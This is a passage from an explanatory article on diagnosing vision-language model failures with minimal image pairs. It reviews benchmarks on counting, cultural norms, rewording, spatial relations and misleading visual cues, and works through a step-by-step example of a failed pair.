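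All five models answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the one the researchers had predicted a model would give if it relied on memory or the surrounding pattern. The main test includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, about half of which are unaltered. Without the illusions, average accuracy falls to 11.4%.

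The researchers also tested several rival explanations:

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The images are unclear | People counted animals' legs after seeing each image for two seconds | 93.75% right on altered images, against 2.12% for the models |
| The images are too small | The same images at 384 and 1,152 pixels | 15.43% and 18.28% right |
| The models need clearer instructions | A request to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible | Accuracy rose by 1.87 points |
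| The background suggests the usual answer | Removing the background | Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and predicted answers fell to 35.12% |

The size of the detail may still matter. Models got 17.57% right on shoe logos but only 0.44% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. Removing the background also involved cropping some images, so part of that gain could come from making the detail more prominent.

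To find out where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model. They trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals, and it was 95.26% accurate. A classifier using the language model's last layer was 89.08% accurate. The model's own answers were only 49.71% accurate, and it nearly always answered "four". The difference between the pictures was therefore still present in the last layer but had little effect on the answers. The Winoground audit lacked this kind of image test, though Vo and colleagues used a different task and model.

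The model also had trouble counting when no familiar object could prompt an answer from memory. It was only 65.52% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, while a classifier on its encoder reached 99.42%. Some of its errors on animals may therefore come from poor counting.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models and 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

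The wrong answers help identify the cause. The models chose the usual count in 77% of their errors. Each question had four options, so choosing at random among the three wrong ones would have given a third, assuming the usual count was one of them. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the usual count was still the most common error. Models were also more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

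Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect:

- Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so recognising the subject in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. Unlike cropping, this leaves the parts the same size.
- Warning models that counts might be unrealistic also raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
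- Letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.
- Increasing the attention that 14 open models gave to the parts raised accuracy by 3.3 points, with the best settings chosen separately for each model.

These gains support the explanation but leave most of the gap open.

How often a model gives the usual answer also depends on the subject. On altered images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 84.5% of counting questions but only 14.5% of questions about industrial scenes. A benchmark's average is therefore little help in working out why a model failed a particular pair.

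### Replacing the image with a description

Some pairs need knowledge that the model may not have. In NormViz, a benchmark from September 2026, one pair shows a plate given as a gift in Japan, with four koi painted on it in one image and three in the other. Four koi are offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". A model could fail this pair by miscounting the fish or by not knowing the custom.

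*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 such pairs for 16 countries. The model classifies the behaviour in each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. Guessing randomly among these three answers would give a paired accuracy (called "group accuracy" in the paper) of about 11%.

To separate seeing from judging, the researchers added a written description of each image, then removed the image and kept only the description:

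| Input | Average of 12 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 18.5% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Image and description | 27.5% | 32.7% | 37.8% |
| Description only | 32.4% | 40.8% | 45.3% |

The first gain suggests that the models had missed something in the images. Even with descriptions, they failed most pairs, which Yerukola and colleagues take as a sign that judging the behaviour is the larger problem.

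But a description also spares a model from having to work out which details matter. The descriptions were the prompts used to generate or find the images, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", and they include the important detail while leaving out most of the rest. This may be why 11 of the 12 models did better with the description alone than with both the description and the image. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't cleanly separate the causes of failure, and they treat the scores with descriptions as generous upper limits.

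The remaining failures also have more than one possible cause. A model may lack knowledge of the custom, or have that knowledge and fail to apply it. Stating the custom beside the description would separate these causes. If the model then answers correctly, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it still fails, the problem is in applying the custom or in the answer categories, since the line between "significant" and "neutral" may be unclear.

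### Having the facts and still answering wrongly

A model can also read all the relevant facts correctly but fail to combine them. In October 2026, Dai, Wang and Xie tested this in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* with pictures of up to eight cards. Each card gives an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. With eight cards, the model must choose three that stay within budget and satisfy several other rules. Only one of the 56 possible combinations is right, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time.

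Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid combination in only 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles. Seeing all the cards at once might have made them harder to read, so the researchers also asked four models about individual cards while showing the full picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every fact about the cards right in 362 of 400 puzzles, but chose a valid combination in only 5.8% of those 362.

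Three more checks narrowed the cause:

- **Text instead of an image:** With the cards' contents written out, Gemma-3-27B's score rose to 33.50%, so most of its failures did not depend on the image.
- **Finding without choosing:** When the question described the right cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified them 97.50% of the time. It solved only 12.25% of the original puzzles.
- **A program to combine the facts:** When Qwen2.5-VL-7B copied out the cards and a program chose the combination, the score rose from 11.75% to 96.75%. The program had the rules in machine-readable form, so it also spared the model from interpreting them.

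The program didn't help every model. Gemma-3-4B usually left out some cards when copying them, and its score fell from 10.25% to 0.50%. The facts had been accessible one at a time, but the model didn't produce them all together.

In one test of 195 puzzles, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's score from 5.64% to 48.21%. A model told to answer immediately may therefore fail because it worked out too little before replying. Testers should repeat failed items with reasoning allowed before concluding that a model can't combine the facts.

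This failure differs from the one Diwan and colleagues proposed. They suspected that models had trouble connecting words to an image, but the card puzzles remain hard when everything is in words. The puzzles also require arithmetic and a search through many combinations, which most minimal pairs don't. Dai and colleagues show that such failures exist, but not how often they explain a failed pair. Testers can still use the method on minimal pairs by asking about each relevant fact before asking the full question.

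### One failed pair, step by step

The following example is invented. A model answers "yes" to "Is there a mug in some grass?" for a mug surrounded by grass and for a mug on a kitchen table with grass growing inside it. The second answer is wrong. The tester runs these checks in order, using a new conversation for each question:

1. **Repeat the pair.** The model gives the same two answers five times, so the failure is unlikely to be a random slip.
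2. **Check the item.** Ten new people each see one photograph with the question and may answer "unanswerable". All ten give the expected answer. If they had disagreed, the tester would have removed the pair and stopped there.
3. **Check for a default "yes".** The tester asks, "Is there some grass in a mug?" The model says "no" for both photographs. It isn't saying "yes" to everything, but is answering as if the mug were surrounded by grass both times.
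4. **Replace the photograph with a description.** The tester writes, "A mug stands on a kitchen table. Grass is growing inside it." The model now answers both questions correctly, so it understands the words and has the knowledge it needs.
5. **Ask about the detail.** Shown the whole second photograph, the model correctly answers "grass" when asked what is inside the mug. The detail is therefore large enough to see. If the model had got this wrong, the tester would have blurred the rest of the photograph, then enlarged the mug. Improvement after blurring would point to distraction or expectation, and improvement only after enlarging would point to size.
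6. **Change the objects.** The tester uses five new pairs with a bucket and sand, since buckets often stand in sand and often contain it. The model passes all five. Random guessing would do this about once in 1,000 attempts.

Most likely, the model's learned associations about mugs and grass override the content of the photograph. If it had also failed the bucket pairs while correctly naming what was inside each bucket, a general failure to use the arrangement in its answer would be more likely. The tester could then let the model reason before answering, or have it describe the photograph and answer from that description.

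One pair can't show how common a cause of failure is, so the tester needs to run the same checks on a random sample of failed pairs. The order of the checks should be fixed beforehand, because a pair with two faults will be counted under whichever one the tester finds first. The tester should also recheck some pairs that the model passed. If only failures are rechecked, any change that makes the answers less predictable will seem to help. In Dai and colleagues' reasoning test, 89 wrong answers became right, but 6 right answers became wrong, which a recheck of the failures alone would have missed.

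## What a passed pair does and does not show

Suppose that the model had passed the mug pair, saying "yes" for the mug surrounded by grass and "no" for the mug with grass growing inside it. If it gives the same two answers every time, luck is an unlikely explanation. The pass then shows that, with this wording and these two photographs, the answer changed correctly when the photograph changed. It doesn't show that the position of the grass caused the change, because one photograph is outdoors and the other is in a kitchen. Broader claims need more evidence:

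| Claim about the model | Evidence needed beyond the passed pair |
|---|---|
| It would answer correctly if asked in other words | Rewordings with the same right answers |
| It didn't learn the answers from the benchmark | New pairs that it can't have trained on |
| It can judge the relation for other objects | Many pairs, with varied objects and scenes |
| It uses the relation, not something that usually accompanies it | Pairs in which the two disagree |

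In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe how an adult who understands "the car is to the left of the truck" can also say what is to the right of the truck, and whether the truck is to the left of the car.

### The same question in other words

A minimal pair tests whether a model's answer changes when it should, but not whether it stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Testing only with rewordings isn't enough either, because a model that always says "yes" gives the same answer to every rewording but fails every pair. A tester can combine the two by asking about both images in two wordings and giving credit only if all four answers are right. A model that guesses at random would then pass one time in 16, and a model that always says "yes" would never pass.

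Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, tested generative vision-language models on SugarCrepe++. Each photograph in the benchmark comes with two correct captions, worded differently, and a wrong one that resembles one of them, which the model has to identify. With the wrong caption listed last, GPT-4o scored 66.56% on captions with an altered relation when asked whether any caption did "not match the image", and 58.69% when asked whether any failed "to correspond with the image". Listing the wrong caption first raised the score for the second wording to 71.19%.

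An older model, BakLLaVA, depended far more on the order of the captions. With one prompt, it found 86.95% of the wrong captions with swapped objects when they came last, but only 30.61% when they came second. It averaged 51.5% over all three positions, while a model that always chose the last caption would average 33.3%. A tester who used only one order could have reported a score as high as 86.95% or as low as 30.61%.

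Khemlani and colleagues varied the task as well as the wording. Their benchmark, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table. The results table shows some of their findings for two open models. The last column gives Llama 3.2's results when it received a written description of each scene instead of the image.

| Task | Idefics2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2, description only |
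|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement about left or right is true | 95% | 86% | 99% |
| Choose a true statement from four, two of which are true | 84% | 86% | 93% |
| Choose a false statement from the same four | 43% | 44% | 85% |
| Fill both blanks in "The … is to the left of the …" | 39% | 26% | 96% |

Chance is 50% for the first three tasks. They all depend on which object is on the left, but they are not strict paraphrases, and choosing a false statement requires the model to handle a negated instruction. Llama 3.2 did much better when given descriptions, so the instructions alone don't explain its failures.

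Changing the test format can also reverse a ranking. On part of NegBench, the caption test that includes negation, Gu and colleagues compared choosing one caption from several with judging each caption separately. Qwen2-VL-7B scored higher than LLaVA-1.5-13B at choosing (69.68% to 62.06%) but lower at judging captions separately (20.87% to 46.75%), where the score combines accepting the right caption with rejecting the wrong ones. InternVL3-8B, the best model at choosing, fell from 93.19% to 54.13%. The second score is stricter, which accounts for part of each drop.

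A newly written question may also be harder than the original. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on versions written directly from the images. Such a drop doesn't show that the wording caused the errors unless the two versions ask for exactly the same thing.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision–Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tests matching models with COCO captions, some reworded without changing their meaning and others made false by changing an object, colour or number. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption above the false one 86.6% of the time, but only 74.7% when the false caption was also reworded. A small SigLIP model scored the original above the false caption, before rewording, 47.4% of the time, slightly below chance. SigLIP classifies photographs well, which requires much the same comparison,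 so its low score here may be due to the test's setup.

### Rewording questions about chest X-rays

Some figures on rewording for current commercial models come from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5-mini removed any that might have a different right answer for some possible X-ray. The laboratory behind the benchmark, saillab, maintains a leaderboard that shows how often a model's yes-or-no answer changes with the wording. In August 2026, it tested current models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections:

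| Model | Reasoning setting | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Low | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 9.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Default | 11.1% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the hardest questions are ones on which models had often changed their answers. Some of the changes may also be correct, because the two wordings may not be equivalent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked GPT-5-mini's judgements of equivalence, the two models disagreed on about 6% to 8% of pairs, which is close to the rates in the table. GPT-5-mini may also have an advantage, since it helped decide which rewordings stayed in the test.

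A model can also get a low rate by ignoring the image. On one collection, MedGemma-1.5-4B changed only 0.8% of its answers, but it had said "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. The leaderboard marks such cases and leaves them out of the model's average.

MedGemma-27B's stability under rewording may come partly from relying on the question. On questions about whether a finding was present, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording changed its answer for 9.4% of the questions, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But when a plain grey image replaced the X-ray, the larger model kept 85.0% of its answers, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. The paper describes a trade-off between stability and use of the image, but it tested only three models this way, and the third, CheXagent, was less stable than MedGemma-4B and also kept more of its answers without the X-ray.

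### Training on the benchmark's pairs

A model can also pass a pair because it has trained on similar ones. *NaturalBench* trained models on half of its English groups and tested them on the other half. Group accuracy rose by 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 for GPT-4o.

The gains don't necessarily mean that the models extracted more information from the photographs. Adjusting the cut-off for each group had raised GPT-4o's group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%, so a model could gain 10 points by learning to repeat its default answer less often. A model trained on the test groups could have memorised the answers, but this experiment kept those groups out of training.

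In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 12,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions that it had got wrong, each pair about one image. On similar pairs with new images, its paired accuracy rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. But text-only classifiers trained on the same questions reached 73.2%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the model's gain could have come from the wording of the questions.

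They then used pairs chosen whether or not the model had failed on them, with answers checked by a person:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All five types of question | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Spatial relations, reworded | 62.0% | 87.3% |
| Negation | 88.7% | 79.7% |

The spatial gain was real, since it held even where the wording pointed to the wrong answer, and most of it survived rewording. But it didn't carry over to every new photograph. Qi and Wang also tested the model on What'sUp, the benchmark of object positions used in the self-training experiments. They asked whether one object was under the other and whether it was on the other, and gave credit only if both answers were right. For photographs of one object under another, the score fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. The score on MMVP, which has different photographs and questions,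 didn't clearly change.

A public benchmark's photographs, questions and answers can all end up in training data. *NaturalBench* recommends replacing test items regularly. Another option is to keep part of the benchmark private and compare each model's scores on the public and private parts.

A lower score on new items doesn't prove that a model had learned the old ones, because the new items may be harder. To check, the tester can give both sets to people and to models that predate the public set. The new set also has to be large enough to detect a real drop. If a model passes about 60% of the groups in both an old set of 1,900 and a new set of 400, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points, so a smaller drop could be due to chance.

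### Two items are a small sample

A model that passes one pair about mugs may fail on buckets or boxes. Five passes out of five still leave a lot of uncertainty, since a model that passes 55% of such pairs would pass all five one time in 20. Ruling out a pass rate below 95% with the same confidence takes about 60 passes without a failure. The pairs also have to cover the objects and scenes that the claim is about.

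Another approach is to link more questions and give credit only when all the answers are right. This makes a group harder to pass by luck, but joint scores also fall simply because there are more chances to make a mistake. The table assumes that mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy on each question | Groups of two | Groups of three | Groups of four | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 6.25% | 1.56% | 0.39% | 0.02% |
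| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

*FRAMEEVIDENCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of three items, each with a question in Chinese and four options. In half of the groups, the images stay the same and the questions ask where one object is relative to another from three points of view: the camera's, a named object's and a fixed direction in the scene. Something on the left from the camera's point of view may be in front from the named object's.

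The best joint score on these groups was 10.4%, or 5 of 48. Nine of the ten open models tested without extra training solved no groups, and the tenth solved one. A model guessing at random would solve none of the 48 groups 47% of the time, so a score of zero does not by itself show a complete failure to change point of view.

Across both halves of the benchmark, these open models answered 26% to 34% of single questions correctly. With 288 questions, the margin of error is about ±5 points, so only the higher scores are clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. The models did poorly on individual questions, and we learn little more from the zero scores.

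GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 did better on single questions than on whole groups. GPT-5.6 got 41% to 50% of single questions right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 39% to 42%, depending on how many worked examples were in the prompt. GPT-5.6 solved between two and five of the 48 groups. Guessing would solve five or more about once in 1,000 attempts, so the best result is above chance, but the 95% interval for the share of groups solved runs from about 5% to 22%. If half of its answers were right and its mistakes were independent, GPT-5.6 would solve six groups on average, so most of the gap between its single-question and group scores comes from requiring three right answers per group. The one person whose results Luo and colleagues report got 98.4% of a sample right.

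The other half of the benchmark tests whether a model changes its answer only when it should. Each group starts with a question and exactly the two to four images needed to answer it. Removing one of these images changes the right answer to "insufficient information", while adding an unnecessary image leaves the answer the same. MiniCPM-V 4.5 got both the original question and the version with an added image right in 47.9% of groups, equal to GPT-5.6's best result. When the second version had an image removed instead, it got both right in only 4.2% of groups, compared with GPT-5.6's best of 22.9%. A model that repeats its first answer can pass the pairs with an added image but always fails those with a removed image, so averaging the two scores would hide poor performance on removed images.

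Groups of three or more prompts are useful when all the answers need to be right together. Many pairs with varied objects are usually better for estimating how widely an ability holds, because a failed group of six doesn't show whether the model got five answers right or none.

### Right answers from a misleading cue

Even a model that passes many new pairs may be relying on a cue that usually accompanies the relation, rather than on the relation itself. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested this with computer-generated scenes and true-or-false statements. In one scene, a pink cube is closer to the camera than a gap between two other objects, so it looks wider than the gap (132 pixels versus 60). The cube is actually narrower (1.12 units versus 1.85) and would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't fit, but all three answered correctly when given a map of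 the scene from above.

The benchmark covers five relations, such as whether one object is taller than another. For each relation, a simple cue in the 2D image gives the right answer for half of the statements and the wrong answer for the rest. The three models were 76% to 86% accurate overall, but 18 to 37 points less accurate when the cue was wrong. On one set of scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass 92% of pairs in which the cue was right for both statements and 37% of pairs in which the cue was wrong for both.

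In ordinary scenes, most pairs would be of the first kind. When Dan placed objects at random, the cues for four of the relations agreed with the truth for 82% to 99% of statements. A high score on such pairs would be weak evidence that a model had worked out the positions of the objects.

Statements with a wrong cue may be harder in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the models use the cue. For two of the relations, these statements involve hidden objects or borderline cases. Without those two relations, the gap is 7 to 29 points. The models ran at low reasoning effort. High effort narrowed but didn't close the gap for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 on the question about fitting through an opening. Given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, all three models got 99% to 100% right, so they could apply the relations once they had the layout.

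*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ContraSense, a benchmark that tries to keep models from relying on common sense, but without using pairs. It has 4,698 five-option questions about generated images, such as a black banana or a cat towering over a city. The best commercial model answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96.04% for people and 20% for guessing.

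This design covers many kinds of surprise, and a model that relies on what is usually true will often fail. But every image is strange, so a model could raise its score by choosing the strangest option. Pairing each image with an ordinary version would expose this strategy, because the strange option would be wrong for the ordinary image. It would also show whether the model could answer the question when nothing was unusual.

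ContraSense has a stricter score, which is the lowest result among the six questions about an image. If each result is either right or wrong, a model has to answer all six correctly, and guessing would achieve this once in 15,625 attempts. The questions cover different abilities, such as counting and naming colours, so a failure on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Where the strongest models stand

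Some older tests no longer separate strong models. What'sUp, introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), uses photographs of the same objects in different positions, so that only the relation changes. A version of BLIP that came close to people on VQA v2 averaged 56% across What'sUp and two related sets. In 2026, Qi and Wang found that Qwen3-VL-8B, before their extra training, chose the right caption for 97.6% of What'sUp's controlled photographs. With an open model of this size scoring so high, the caption test leaves almost no room to rank stronger ones. The yes-or-no version is harder, as the 84.5% for "under" shows.

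Models still have much room to improve on other tests. People did far better than the best commercial model on ContraSense and than Claude Sonnet 5 on CounterCount's altered images. GPT-5.6's best result on FrameEvidence's three points of view was above chance, but it failed nine groups in ten.

The strongest NaturalBench and Winoground results given earlier are from models released in 2025. Those models still scored below people, but newer ones may have caught up, so the results don't show whether either benchmark is solved today.

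### Whether consistent answers amount to understanding

One view is that a model understands a relation if it reliably tells cases where the relation holds from cases where it doesn't. People judge one another's understanding this way. If a model can say which of any two objects is on the left, in any wording, and can draw the obvious conclusions, then someone who denies that it understands "left" can't predict any checkable mistake. The model doesn't have to be perfect, since the crowd workers failed 14.5% of Winoground's groups.

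The other view is that telling cases apart is necessary for understanding a scene but not enough to show it, because different processes can give the same answers. A model that compares widths in pixels will be right about most photographs without working out where the objects are. On this view, a model that understands the scene should also be able to use its layout for other tasks.

Dan tested this by having the models draw each scene from above. On a scale where 0 is a layout copied from the flat picture and 1 is the true layout, GPT-5.5's maps scored −0.01 and 0.12 on two sets of scenes, and Opus 5.5's scored 0.60 and 0.63. Opus 5.5's scores are close to what studies of human observers have found, so if a partly flattened layout ruled out understanding in a model, it would also rule it out in people.

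In practice, the two views differ mainly in how much testing they require. Consistent answers are good evidence of understanding when the pairs cover many objects and wordings, include cases where the usual cues mislead, and are new to the model. A single benchmark rarely meets these conditions. Passing a pair is also not strictly necessary for understanding, because a model that grasps the relation can still fail if the item is faulty or the model falls back on a default answer.

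A claim about a model is easier to check if it states what the test covered. For example, other researchers can test "tells left from right for pairs of household objects, in three wordings" more easily than "understands spatial relations", because they would have to guess which objects, relations and wordings the second claim includes.
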